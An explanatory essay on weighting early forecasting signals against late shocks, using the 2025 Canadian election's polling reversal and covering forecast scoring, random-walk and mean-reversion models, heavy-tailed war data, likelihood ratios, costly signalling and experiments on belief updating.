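# How much weight early signals deserve when late shocks dominate outcomes

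## Early signals, late shocks and the Canadian election of 2025

An early signal is information that people use to predict an outcome well before it is settled, such as an opinion poll a year before a vote, a risk score for a country that may slide into war, a cost report on a half-built power station, or a company's promise about its future conduct. A late shock is a later event that changes the outcome and that nobody could have predicted from the signal. Forecasters, governments and investors rely on early signals because they have to act before the outcome is known. How much they should rely on them depends on how often late shocks occur and how much they change outcomes.

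The Canadian federal election of 28 April 2025 is close to an extreme case. At the start of that year the Conservative Party, led by Pierre Poilievre, had enjoyed a double-digit lead over the governing Liberals for 18 months, as Ljunggren reported for Reuters. Éric Grenier runs the Poll Tracker of the public broadcaster CBC, which averages published polls and converts them into seats. On 6 January he had the Conservatives at 44% and the Liberals at 20%, a picture he looked back on in *Barring a polling upset, Mark Carney's Liberals will win* (2025). He projected 206 to 244 Conservative seats, where 172 of the 343 make a majority, and put the odds of a Liberal victory below 1%. None of this was new. In July 2024 the projection site 338Canada already gave the Conservatives a 99% chance of a majority, according to GZERO Media's *What's better than a poll?*

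On 6 January Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign once the Liberals had chosen a successor. In *Trudeau Resigns as Trade War Looms*, Christopher Hernandez-Roy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cited a 98% probability that the Conservatives would form the next government. He dismissed margins of error as insignificant with a gap that wide, and concluded that the Conservatives were "almost certainly" going to win a majority unless they made major campaign mistakes. He also discussed Donald Trump's pledge to put a 25% tariff on Canada on his first day as US president, named the former central banker Mark Carney as a possible Liberal leader, and allowed that a new leader could shift the polls. Nearly all the factors behind what followed were therefore known in January, but the probability he cited left only about a 2% chance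 that the Conservatives would not form the next government.

### How the lead disappeared

Trudeau's resignation did little at first to change the Conservatives' lead. A week later, Grenier's newsletter, The Writ, still had them 23 points ahead, and he thought it safer to say that not much had changed. *Projection Update* (Grenier, 2025) reported that the gap was again 23 points on 20 January, the day Trump took office.

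The Conservative lead then began to shrink. Trump threatened crippling tariffs and talked of making Canada the 51st US state. A survey of 24 to 26 January in Leger's *Federal Politics* (2025) had the Conservatives 18 points ahead. In mid-February a Nanos poll had them ahead by seven, 39% to 32%, and the firm's founder told Ljunggren that "the big change is Trump". Ipsos, polling from 21 to 24 February, found the Liberals two points ahead, though they had trailed by 26 six weeks earlier, according to Voice Online's *Liberals take lead for first time since 2021*. Averages moved more slowly than single polls. In *Do the Liberals stand a chance after all?*, Moscrop (2025) noted that 338Canada's average still had the Conservatives ahead by less than ten points in late February.

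The Liberals elected Carney leader on 9 March. He became prime minister on 14 March and called the election on 23 March (Beaumont, 2025, *Centre-left Liberals make stunning comeback to win Canadian election*). The Angus Reid Institute's *Conservatives Crumble* (2025) put the Liberals five points ahead in mid-March; the same pollster had them 29 points behind in late December. On 18 March they took the lead in Grenier's seat projection for the first time since June 2023, by 163 seats to 147 (Grenier, 2025, *Projection Update*). FlowingData's *Sharp flip in probabilities of parties winning Canada election* (2025) put their odds of winning at 98% by 16 April. On election morning, Grenier gave them an 89% chance of winning the most seats and a 70% chance of winning a majority.

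The Liberals won the most seats but fell three seats short of a majority. BBC's *How Canada voted* gives the count after recounts as 169 Liberals to 144 Conservatives and reports that Poilievre lost his own seat. The Liberals won 43.7% of the vote to the Conservatives' 41.3%, as Passafiume (2025) reported for the Canadian Press. Turnout was 69%, the highest since 1993, according to Elections Canada's *Report on the 45th General Election of April 28, 2025* (2025).

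The January polls were close to the final result for the Conservatives, who stood at 44% and finished at 41.3%. But the Liberals rose from 20% to 43.7%, and the left-wing New Democratic Party (NDP) fell from 19% to 6.3%. The early polls failed to predict how voters who did not want a Conservative government would divide, and that division decided the election because the leading candidate in each district takes the seat.

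### Bad measurement, changed conditions, too much certainty

A forecast built on an early signal can fail because the measurement was poor, because conditions changed after an accurate measurement, or because the forecaster claimed more certainty than the signal could support. Better polling fixes only the first of these problems.

Bad measurement is the easiest explanation to rule out for Canada. 338Canada (2025) lists an Abacus Data poll of 7 January with a 27-point Conservative lead, and a second 338Canada (2025) entry for the same date has an EKOS poll with a 16-point lead. Part of the gap probably came from method. Grenier reported a theory from the head of Abacus that paid online panels give steadier readings, while automated calls and text messages pick up whichever party's supporters feel energised that week. But either poll implied a comfortable Conservative majority, with 241 seats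 on the Abacus figures and 194 on the EKOS figures. Grenier's own minimum, which allowed for massive polling error, was 180.

The final polls were also accurate, missing the Liberal-Conservative margin by an average of 1.4 points across 15 pollsters, according to Grenier in The Writ. The January polls can't be checked this way because nobody voted then. But the margin swung by about 26 points between 6 January and the vote, and it is not plausible that every pollster was wrong by that much in January and then almost exactly right in April.

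Observers mostly agree on what caused the reversal but less on which cause mattered most, and one election cannot settle that because the causes arrived together. Beaumont thinks Trump mattered most. English, who directs political analytics at the pollster YouGov, also puts Trump first, followed by the removal of a prime minister whose net favourability had sunk to −52, and the weakness of Poilievre, who stood at about −20 even when his party led by 20 points or more. The Angus Reid Institute adds that the Conservatives lost the carbon tax as a target. The flat polls in the week after Trudeau's announcement are only weak evidence that Trump was the main cause, since Carney launched his leadership campaign in the same fortnight and voters may have needed time to look at him.

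It is also unclear how much of this was strictly a late shock. Poilievre's poor ratings were public while his party was far ahead, and they suggested that much of the lead came from dislike of Trudeau. In Leger's late-January survey, a quarter of those not planning to vote Liberal said they might reconsider under a new leader, and 44% of NDP voters were likely to switch. A forecaster who looked at these figures could have seen that the lead was softer than it appeared. But no one could have predicted from the polls that an American president would threaten to annex the country and that voters would rally to the government in response.

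338Canada explains in *Federal Projections* (2026) that its odds are for an election held today, and Grenier (2025) worded his own odds the same way in late March. Read that way, the 98% chance in early January was probably fair, because the Conservatives would almost surely have won a vote that week. The mistake was to treat it as the odds for an election that was months away.

The lead time, from the forecast on 6 January to the election on 28 April, was 112 days, or 16 weeks. The CSIS analyst knew roughly how long it would be, since he expected parliament to return on 24 March, the opposition to bring the government down, and a campaign of at least 37 days to follow. The law allowed the vote to come as late as 20 October, 41 weeks after the forecast. A polling average from 6 January doesn't account for what can happen over 16 weeks, let alone 41, and a margin of error covers only the chance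 that the sample misrepresents opinion on the day. In *338 Update* (2025), Philippe Fournier, who founded 338Canada, recalled that people first doubted a 10-point lead could grow, then doubted it could pass 20, and that once it reached 25 it looked insurmountable.

A careful forecaster assessing the change of leader would usually have started with the base rate, meaning how often an outcome occurs in comparable cases, before considering the particular signal. Grenier gives two comparable cases, John Turner in 1984 and Kim Campbell in 1993. Both were new prime ministers who surged in the polls as Carney did, then led their parties to their worst results ever at the time. The base rate for a lasting surge was therefore zero out of two. That was a reason to doubt a comeback, but very weak grounds for putting its probability at 1%. If such surges lasted one time in four, two failures in a row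 would occur 56% of the time (0.75 × 0.75).

This kind of overconfidence can be tested formally. *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024) states that for any sound probability forecast, the expected value of tomorrow's forecast, given what is known today, equals today's forecast. Swings from 90% to 10% should therefore be very rare, and a method that regularly produces them is flawed. A sound forecast of 1% should climb to 98% only about one time in a hundred. Odds for an election held today are exempt because they aren't forecasts, but anyone who quotes them as a prediction has to meet the same test.

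### Keeping score

Judging forecasters requires many forecasts, and calibration is the most intuitive measure. A forecaster is calibrated if events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. 338Canada's *The Record So Far* covers 2,382 districts in 19 Canadian elections. Where the model gave the favourite a 70% to 90% chance, the favourite won 82% of the time. In the 90% to 99.9% band, the favourite won 93% of the time, which is near the bottom of the range. The favourite lost in 16 of the 1,096 districts labelled safe, a label that now requires odds of at least 99.9% and formerly required 99.5%. Even at the older threshold, no more than five or six losses would be expected.

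The model is good but slightly overconfident at its highest probabilities, even though this record tests only how well it turns opinion into seats, with no months of campaigning in between. The districts are also not independent tests, because when a provincial race moves, the model gets many seats wrong together. It called 64% of districts correctly in Nova Scotia in 2021 and 98% there in 2024.

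A forecaster who says 50% for every two-party race will be calibrated if each party wins half of them, but those forecasts don't show which party is more likely to win any given race. The Brier score rewards both calibration and telling likely from unlikely cases. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. A 98% forecast of a Conservative government scores 0.98², or 0.96, because the Conservatives lost. An 80% forecast would have scored 0.64, and a 50% forecast 0.25. Had the Conservatives won, the 98% forecast would have scored 0.0004 and the 80% forecast 0.04. Forecasting 98% instead of 80% could therefore improve the score by only about 0.04 but worsen it by 0.32.

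Two further measures describe the signal more than the person using it. The first, R², is the share of the variance in outcomes (their average squared distance from the mean) that a signal accounts for, from 0 to 1. If the final vote shares in a large set of elections have a variance of 100, and 70 of this remains after an analyst uses early polls to predict them, R² is 0.30. A low R² means that most of the variance came from sources other than the signal, including later events.

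A false alarm is a warning of an event that does not happen. The CSIS analyst saw a reasonable chance that the separatist Bloc Québécois would overtake the Liberals and become the official opposition, but the Bloc won 22 seats, 147 fewer than the Liberals. If forecasters issue 50 warnings and five of the events happen, 45 were false alarms. Whether that record is acceptable depends on how the burden of preparing unnecessarily compares with the harm of being unprepared.

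### Why one reversal proves little

These measures are of little use when applied to Canada alone. An event with a 2% chance happens about one time in fifty, and there are far more than fifty elections to forecast, so some upsets this unlikely are to be expected. Grenier calls the Canadian case probably the biggest reversal of fortunes in modern Canadian political history. It is famous because the lead collapsed, which makes it a poor guide to ordinary polling leads. Estimating how often a 24-point lead 16 weeks before an election holds requires counting the leads that held as well as those that collapsed.

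Even a fairly long series may be too short. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) argue that US presidential elections are so infrequent that society lacks the data to evaluate forecasts of them empirically. *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) reproduces the passage.

Judging how much weight early signals deserve takes collections of cases. Probability theory shows how far a forecast should move for a given signal when shocks are large, but not how large the shocks are in a particular field. In controlled experiments, the size of the shocks is known because the experimenter sets the true odds, and the results show whether people overreact or underreact to weak evidence. Archives of polls from many countries, which recently added the 2026 US midterms, show how well a lead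 predicts the result at each distance from the vote. Conflict forecasts, cost records from large projects and scored predictions by experts extend the same question to wars, budgets and world events, where definitions are looser and the events often rarer. The record is thinnest for AI companies' safety promises and AI legislation, which have only a few years of dated statements and votes.

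## The mathematics of weighting an early signal

Consider an outcome that becomes known on a fixed date, such as the margin between two parties on election day. On any earlier day there is already a true margin, the one that a vote held that day would produce. Call this the present state. Two equations connect it to what a forecaster sees and to what a forecaster wants to know:

outcome = present state + later shocks

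signal = present state + measurement noise

If the signal is a poll, the noise comes from sampling and from each pollster's methods, and the later shocks are everything that moves opinion between the poll and the vote. In the simplest case, the noise and the later shocks each average zero and are independent of the present state and of each other. Real cases often violate these assumptions, sometimes badly, but the simple version is enough to clear up a common confusion about what "weight" means.

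### How far to move and how sure to be

Suppose a forecaster has many past cases, each with an early signal and an eventual outcome, and fits the straight line that predicts the outcomes with the smallest average squared error. The slope of that line is how much the forecast should change for each one-unit change in the signal. It equals the covariance of signal and outcome (a measure of how much the two vary together) divided by the variance of the signal.

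Write V for the variance of the present state across cases, N for the variance of the noise and S for the variance of the later shocks. The signal and the outcome have only the present state in common, so their covariance is V. The variance of the signal is V + N. Therefore:

slope = V / (V + N)

R² is the squared covariance divided by both variances. The variance of the outcome is V + S, which gives:

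R² = V² / [(V + N) × (V + S)] = slope × V / (V + S)

S appears in R² but not in the slope. Later shocks that average zero make the forecast less certain but give no reason to raise or lower it. Noise in the signal lowers both the slope and R², because a very high reading is probably high partly by luck, and that luck will not carry over to the outcome.

"Weight" can mean how far to move a forecast or how sure to be of it, and one can be high when the other is low. A perfectly measured signal that arrives when only 4% of the eventual variance has accumulated has an R² of 0.04 but a slope of 1. The best forecast therefore moves one for one with the signal, but the range around it should be wide.

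A random walk, a process in which every shock lasts, illustrates the trade-off. The walk starts at zero and takes 100 steps, each an independent shock with variance 1, so after 25 steps V is 25 and S is 75. Every reading carries noise with variance 25, or a standard deviation (the square root of the variance, roughly the typical size of a miss) of 5. The table shows what a forecaster should conclude from a reading of +10 at different dates, assuming the shocks and the noise follow a bell curve.

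| Step of the reading | Slope | R² | Forecast of the outcome | Standard deviation of the error | Chance that the outcome is above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 70% |
| 50 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 6.7 | 8.2 | 79% |
| 75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 7.5 | 6.6 | 87% |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 8.0 | 4.5 | 96% |

Between steps 25 and 75, the slope rises by half, while R² grows to 4.5 times its earlier value. Four independent readings at step 25 would cut the noise variance to 6.25 and raise the slope to 0.8, but R² would reach only 0.20. Even perfect measurement at step 25 would raise R² only to 0.25, because three quarters of the outcome's variance arises later.

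Shocks do reduce the weight of an old reading when a newer one exists, because the shocks between the two make the old one a noisier guide to the current value. QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* sets out the economist John Muth's 1960 result that revising an expectation by a fixed fraction of each new surprise is optimal when the observed series is a random walk plus independent noise. With the numbers above and a long run of daily readings, the newest reading gets 18% of the weight and one from ten days earlier gets 2.5%. If the daily shocks had four times the variance, those weights would be 33% and 0.6%.

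Modern polling models work the same way. Tierney and Volfovsky (2024), in *Bias and excess variance in election polling*, treat polls as noisy measurements of preferences that follow a random walk, and their method automatically gives less weight to early polls where opinion is volatile. That weight is relative to later polls, so a forecaster in January who has only January polls should not shrink the lead just because the next few months may be eventful.

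### Shocks that fade

Under mean reversion, shocks fade and values return towards a long-run level. If 98% of any gap from that level survives each day, 82% of it survives 10 days (0.98 to the tenth power) and 13% survives 100 days. The slope shrinks by the same factor. If a perfectly measured lead is 10 points above its long-run level, the forecast should be 8.2 points above that level 10 days ahead and 1.3 points above it 100 days ahead.

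Levene and Fenner (2020), in *A stochastic differential equation approach*, model British polls before the 2017 and 2019 elections as a process pulled towards a long-run level in proportion to its distance from that level. The correlation between today's value and a later one decays exponentially. They then add together several such processes with different speeds, because the correlation in real polls may fade more slowly than a single exponential.

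The random-walk and mean-reversion models imply different accounts of what campaigns do. Kaplan, Park and Gelman (2011), in *Understanding persuasion and activation in presidential campaigns*, describe the random walk as the view that support is equally likely to rise or fall at any moment, and suggest that journalists borrowed it from the stock market. Under mean reversion, party loyalty and the economy largely determine the result, and the campaign helps voters reach positions they were already inclined to take. They cite 1988, when Michael Dukakis led George Bush by 10 points and informed experts were still fairly sure that Bush would win.

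Suppose those experts had thought the long-run level was a 7-point Bush win. With 0.98 of the gap surviving each day and 100 days to go, they should have forecast a Bush win of about 5 points while Dukakis was 10 ahead. The forecast depends on the long-run level, which the polls of the day don't supply, and it goes wrong if that level moves, as it may when a party changes leader. Polling archives could show which model fits real elections better.

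Mean reversion also limits how uncertain the distant future can be. With daily shocks of variance 1, a random walk has a standard deviation of 10 after 100 days, and it keeps growing. The standard deviation of the mean-reverting process with 0.98 survival levels off at about 5, because old shocks fade as new ones arrive. In that process, a perfectly measured signal has an R² of 0.67 at 10 days and under 0.02 at 100. An early signal can be almost useless even when the outcome is fairly predictable from other information, so a low R² for early polls doesn't by itself show that late shocks dominate.

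The choice of model also determines whether the timing of a shock matters. In a random walk, a 10-point shock adds 10 points on election day whenever it happens. Under mean reversion, it matters most if it comes late. *Opinion dynamics under electoral shocks in competitive campaigns* (Filho and Crokidakis, 2026) simulates 1,000 voters, 10% of whom back candidate A, then applies a shock that converts each opponent with a probability of 30% per time step. Average support for A rises to 37% after one step and 56% after two, which is enough to reverse the result. When voters have no memory, average support stays where the shock left it. When they remember their past choices, they resist the shock, and it has the most effect when it comes close to the election.

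But their review of earlier work includes a model in which late shocks do almost nothing once a population is near consensus, while early shocks can decide the outcome. Early advantages compound in processes like that. If a gap grows by 2% a day instead of shrinking, it is about seven times as large after 100 days, and the slope on an early signal is well above 1. These simulations aren't evidence about real voters, but they show that "late events matter most" depends on particular assumptions and is not a general rule.

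### Rare large shocks

A forecaster can convert a lead into a probability of winning by estimating how widely the later shocks spread. In a random walk, the standard deviation of their sum grows with the square root of the time left. If it is 5 points with 100 days left, it is 2.5 with 25 days left, so a 5-point lead gives an 84% chance of winning at 100 days and 98% at 25. Madeka (2017) used this principle in *Accurate Prediction of Electoral Outcomes* to forecast the 2016 US presidential election. He criticised the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight for reporting 90% in August and 55% in October, arguing that early forecasts should be closer to 50% because more can still happen.

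Widening the bell curve isn't enough when some shocks are of a different kind. If one side has a 25-point lead and later shocks have a standard deviation of 5 points, it loses only if a shock of five standard deviations goes against it, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 million. Suppose there is also a 10% chance of one extra shock with a standard deviation of 15 points, such as a scandal, a change of leader or a foreign crisis. When that happens, the combined standard deviation is 15.8 points and the side that is ahead loses 5.7% of the time. Its overall chance of losing is then about 0.6%, roughly 20,000 times higher than without the extra shock.

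Adding the same rare shock hardly affects a close race, lowering the leader's chance of winning with a 5-point lead from 84% to 82%. Rare shocks matter most to near-certain forecasts, because ordinary shocks already produce most of the upsets in close races. In this example, the rare shock accounts for about a fifth of the losses from a 5-point lead and practically all of the losses from a 25-point lead.

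A forecaster who measures average volatility correctly can still underestimate the chance of a late reversal. The mixture of ordinary and rare shocks has an overall standard deviation of 6.9 points. A bell curve with that standard deviation gives the 25-point leader a 0.014% chance of losing, about one fortieth of the chance under the mixture. The leader's risk depends mainly on how often the rare shock occurs and how large it is. If its standard deviation were 30 points instead of 15, the chance of losing would be 2%. Months of quiet polling provide very little evidence about either number, so a forecast of 99.9% rests mostly on assumptions about events that the forecaster has seldom or never observed. On the bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, Canada's 26-point swing in 2025 would have been practically impossible.

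Madeka's test of heavier-tailed errors is consistent with this. When he replaced the bell curve for individual states with a distribution that allows more extreme errors, the probabilities changed little, and he doubted that heavier tails mattered unless a landslide was a real possibility. That is what one should expect in a fairly close contest, but it would be a mistake to apply the conclusion to a race with a 25-point lead.

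A model that allows for extreme shocks can still underreact to them. 50+1's *Making polling averages react to campaign events* (2026) describes a polling average based on a random walk whose daily steps are usually tiny but occasionally large. Eric Swalwell suspended his campaign for governor of California on 13 April 2026, and polls soon had him in the low single digits, but the average still had him at 11.8% on 28 April. The typical step was about 0.3 points a day, so the model treated the collapse mainly as noise, and a second component still included polls from before he withdrew.

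To fix this, the modellers entered the date of the event by hand, let the average move up to ten times as far per day for about two weeks, and based most of the second component on new polls. The estimate dropped to 3.2%. This works for describing the present, because someone can see that a shock has occurred. A forecaster looking months ahead has no date to enter and can only allow for the frequency and size of such events.

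### When one event outweighs the rest

In some fields, extreme outcomes are so large that averages and variances stop being useful guides. War is the standard example. The Second World War caused 16.6 million battle deaths, about 2,100 times the 7,900 caused by the median interstate war since 1823 (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025, *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*).

Statisticians describe such outcomes with a power law, in which the probability of exceeding a given size falls by a constant factor each time the size doubles. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) illustrates this with human height. If Americans' heights followed a power law with the present average of about 1.7 metres, some 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone measuring people one by one would record many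 tiny heights before a single person sharply raised the average.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts from the past two thousand years, each with more than 3,000 casualties. One of their tools is the ratio of the largest event to the sum of all events so far. As data accumulate, this ratio quickly falls towards zero for heights or exam marks, but it never settled for war casualties, so one new war could still outweigh much of the record. Their estimate of the tail implies that a war which has reached some very large size has about a 63% chance of doubling it and about a 21% chance of reaching ten times that size, so a huge war's current size is a very poor guide to its final size.

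A tail this heavy implies an infinite average. Cirillo and Taleb point out that this can't be true, because no war can kill more people than exist. Once they impose that ceiling, the average for conflicts above 145,000 casualties, scaled to today's population, is about 37 million, twice the average in the sample. The sample average is too low because the sample is missing most of the worst possible events.

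R² is a ratio of variances, so it is unreliable when one case supplies most of the variance. It then mainly reflects whether the signal happened to be right about that case. The usual remedy is to work with logarithms, where an increase from 1,000 to 10,000 deaths counts the same as one from 10,000 to 100,000. A forecaster can then apply the slope and R² formulas to the logarithms, but has to be careful when converting the results back to the original scale.

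Clauset and colleagues model each year's battle deaths in a war as the previous year's multiplied by an escalation factor. In 1,415 year-to-year changes from civil wars, a tenfold rise was about as likely as a tenfold fall. These shocks average zero on a logarithmic scale but not in deaths, because from 1,000 deaths a year, a tenfold fall means 900 fewer deaths and a tenfold rise means 9,000 more. The typical war therefore does not get worse, but the average across wars rises, and a forecaster has to decide which of the two to predict.

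Researchers disagree much more about whether these methods also show that war is as likely as ever. Cirillo and Taleb found that conflicts with at least 5 million casualties occurred on average 93 years apart, so several decades without one prove little. Clauset calculated that an unchanged process would have a 62% chance of producing a period as quiet as 1940 to 2003, and that the calm would have to last about another century before it could be statistically distinguished from luck.

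van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, found no convincing decline in raw battle deaths either. But after dividing by world population, he put the probability of a decline from 1947 onwards above 0.66. Clauset objects that dividing by a fast-growing population produces an apparent decline almost regardless of what wars are doing, and that there is little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population. Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, in *After the Hemoclysm*, sidestep part of that dispute with a different dataset of 252 conventional wars since 1800, in which new wars start much less often after 1950. They argue that the usual interstate data omit many wars outside Europe and so make the nineteenth century look too peaceful.

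The critics have a good case against the strongest version of the claim. Cirillo and Taleb wrote in 2015 that the data gave no evidence for or against a structural change, which is a fair reading of a record with so few extreme events. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) goes further and claims that the risk has "not been decreasing", which does not follow from a failure to detect a decline. However, the critics accept that war sizes have a heavy tail, which is what matters for judging early signals.

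### Likelihood ratios

Many early signals are yes-or-no events, such as a warning, a resignation or a signed pledge, and slopes suit them badly. Bayes' rule does the same job. In the form that van Weezel uses, the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the evidence is proportional to its probability beforehand times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Write this once for the hypothesis and once for its opposite, divide one by the other, and the constant of proportionality cancels:

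odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the signal if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose an event occurs in 10% of comparable cases, so the odds are 1 to 9. A warning sign appears in 60% of the cases where the event follows and in 20% of the others, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. If the sign is absent, the ratio is 40% to 80%, or 0.5, and the probability falls to about 5%.

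A rare event can remain unlikely even after a signal that looks strong. If a sign appears before 90% of events and in only 10% of other cases, its likelihood ratio is 9. For an event with a base rate of 1%, the sign raises the probability to only about 8%, so eleven out of twelve warnings will be false alarms.

Late shocks push the likelihood ratio towards 1, at which point the signal is uninformative. In the random walk above, a positive reading at step 25 is about 1.6 times as likely if the walk ends above zero as if it ends below. At step 75 the ratio is 3.3. Even with perfect measurement, the ratio at step 25 would be only 2.

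Likelihood ratios can be multiplied together only if the signals are independent given whether the hypothesis is true. Five such signals, each with a ratio of 1.6, would multiply the odds by about 10, but five commentators repeating one poll with that ratio would multiply them by only 1.6. In the Canadian case, the many confident forecasts of January 2025 relied on largely the same polls, so their agreement added little evidence.

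### Costly signals

When the signal is a party's statement about its own intentions, the likelihood ratio depends on how likely a party without those intentions is to say the same thing. The economist Michael Spence modeled this problem in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), where employers can't observe how productive applicants are. In his example, less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and more productive workers are worth 2. Education doesn't raise productivity, but each unit costs a less productive worker 1 and a more productive worker 0.5.

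Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker doesn't get the education, because it would cost 1.5 and raise pay by only 1. A more productive worker does, because it costs 0.75 for the same raise. Employers can then identify the more productive workers perfectly by their education, even though it taught them nothing useful. If the requirement were 0.8 units, both kinds of worker would get the education, and if it were 2.5 units, neither would. In both cases, employers would learn nothing from it.

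The signal works because sending it is harder for one kind of worker than for the other. A large expense that everyone would find equally worthwhile has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't help tell the two kinds apart. The same reasoning applies to promises. If 95% of sincere companies and 90% of insincere ones would publish a pledge, publishing it raises the probability of sincerity from 50% to 51%. If 90% of sincere companies but only 30% of insincere ones would take an expensive step, taking it raises the probability from 50% to 75%.

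Spence's model is about a fixed quality, but intentions can change, so a costly step is evidence of what a party intends now. Suppose that 30% of sincere companies will abandon their intention before the promise falls due, perhaps because of new management or a new competitor, and that insincere ones never keep their promises. Then a company is about 53% likely to keep its promise after a costly step and 36% likely after a cheap pledge. That gap is 30% smaller than it would be if sincere companies never changed their minds.

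The timing of the cost also matters. Money a company has already spent gives it no reason to keep a promise next year, since it can't recover the money either way. A deposit it would forfeit by breaking the promise still gives it a reason to keep the promise when circumstances change. The deposit can therefore reduce later shocks as well as reveal the company's present intention.

### When a weak signal justifies action

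Whether to act on a signal is a separate question from how accurate it is. Weather forecasters use what they call the cost-loss rule. If protecting against an event costs a certain amount, and failing to protect leads to an avoidable loss when the event happens, the expected loss from doing nothing is the probability times the avoidable loss. Acting is cheaper on average when:

probability > cost of acting / loss avoided

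If protection costs 2 and avoids a loss of 100, it is worth buying whenever the probability of the loss is above 2%. A signal with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises a probability of 1% to about 3%. That signal is weak by most standards, and the loss is still unlikely, but protection is now worth buying. If protection costs 40, the threshold is 40%, and the same signal should not change the decision.

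Under this rule, when only one warning in ten comes true, acting on every warning is worthwhile as long as protection costs less than a tenth of the loss it would prevent. Nine false alarms out of ten would therefore be acceptable for closing storm shutters but far too many for evacuating a city.

It also shows which errors in probability matter. Suppose someone would lose 1,000 if the 25-point leader lost, and can insure against this for 1. The insurance is worth buying if the leader's chance of losing is above 0.1%. The bell curve puts that chance below 0.1%, but including rare shocks raises it to about 0.6%. For the candidate 5 points ahead, the same correction raises the chance of losing from 16% to 18%, which would change few decisions.

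The rule treats the avoidable loss as known, which is a weakness when losses have heavy tails. If the true average loss is twice the average in the historical record, as in Cirillo and Taleb's estimate for large wars, the right threshold for action is half as high. The rule also leaves out the option of waiting. A better signal will usually arrive later, and waiting makes sense if protection will still be available at a similar price. If protection will cost much more by then, or takes a year to put in place, the early signal may be the only useful one.

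### Where the model breaks

The algebra assumed that later shocks are independent of the present state, which is false in civil wars. Clauset and colleagues found that conflicts with more than about 500 battle deaths in a year tended to de-escalate the next year and that smaller ones tended to escalate. Part of this pattern is an artefact, because their data leave out years with fewer than 25 deaths, so small wars that stay in the data have little room to shrink. But the de-escalation of very large civil wars is probably real, and it resembles mean reversion. A forecaster can lower the slope to account for it.

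An early signal deserves even less weight when it provokes later shocks that offset it. A governing party with terrible polls can replace its leader, as Canada's Liberals did in 2025, and the change then moves opinion. Suppose such reactions take 0.2 points off the eventual outcome for each point of the signal. The slope then falls by 0.2, from 0.5 to 0.3 at step 25 of the random walk. A slope estimated from past cases already includes the usual reactions, but it stays accurate only while people keep reacting as they did before. If parties become quicker to remove unpopular leaders, the old slope will overstate how much of a new polling lead is likely to last.

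Reactions can also reinforce the signal. Tierney and Volfovsky note that candidates use polls to allocate campaign resources, and voters may use them to decide whom to support strategically or whether to vote. A trailing candidate who loses donors because of a poll may then lose by more than the poll implied. Kaplan and colleagues expect such feedback to be small in US presidential elections, which have long campaigns and two well-known parties, but expect primaries and races with many candidates to be much less stable.

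Warnings about disasters are the hardest case because their purpose is to change the outcome. Suppose a risk score flags 100 countries, 30 of which would go to war if nobody intervened, while 5% of unflagged countries go to war. Mediators concentrate on the flagged countries and prevent 25 of the 30 wars, so 5% of flagged countries go to war too. A researcher with only the scores and the outcomes would calculate a likelihood ratio of 1 and conclude that the score contained no information, even though the mediators had used it to decide where to go. To measure the score's value, the researcher needs cases in which nobody acted on the warning, or a separate estimate of how many wars the mediators prevented.

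## Experiments on how people weigh weak and early signals

Bayes' rule determines how far a belief should move after a signal, but applying it requires the likelihood ratio. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets that ratio by choosing the contents of an urn or a deck of cards, and can therefore calculate the correct belief and measure how far people's beliefs are from it. People overreact if they update more than Bayes' rule warrants and underreact if they update less.

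For a long time the experiments seemed to contradict each other, because people revised their beliefs too slowly in some and jumped to conclusions from tiny samples in others. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky reconciled these results in 1992, in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, by separating the strength of evidence (how extreme it looks), which people mainly respond to, from its weight (how reliable it is).

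*Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) gives the example of a coin that is biased either 70% towards heads or 70% towards tails. Getting 32 heads in 60 flips is stronger evidence of a bias towards heads than getting four in five, because only the difference between the number of heads and tails matters here. That difference is 4 in the longer run and 3 in the shorter one, which gives likelihood ratios in favour of heads of about 30 and 13. Most people find the four out of five more convincing, since 32 out of 60 looks like the result of a fair coin. A 24-point polling lead 16 weeks before an election resembles the short run of flips, because the number is large and people can easily overlook how reliable it is as a forecast.

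### Has the process changed?

Massey and Wu applied the idea to situations that can change while people watch them. In their first experiment, a computer drew balls from a mostly red urn, but before each draw it might switch permanently to a mostly blue one. After every draw, participants stated the probability that the switch had happened. The urns were split 60/40, 75/25 or 90/10, and the chance of a switch was 2%, 5%, 10% or 20% per draw, figures that participants could see throughout. Forty people from the University of Chicago each judged 18 sequences of ten draws, gaining or losing up to 10 cents per judgment. They earned $11.62 on average, compared with the $14.23 they would have earned by applying Bayes' rule.

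Massey and Wu hypothesized that people react to the signals and pay too little attention to the system producing them, a tendency they call system neglect. If so, people should overreact most when signals are noisy and change is rare, and underreact most when signals are precise and change is common.

The raw results support this less clearly than the usual summary suggests. People underreacted in 11 of the 12 conditions, so the conditions differed mainly in how much people underreacted. With the most precise urns and the highest switch rate, a blue ball should have raised the typical estimate by 23 points but raised it by 12. With the noisiest urns and the lowest switch rate, it should have raised the estimate by 5.6 points but raised it by 2.2. The first shortfall is larger in points but slightly smaller as a proportion. Better evidence comes from a model that Massey and Wu fitted to all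 the judgments, in which people behaved as if a 2% chance of a switch were about 3.4% and a 20% chance were about 10%.

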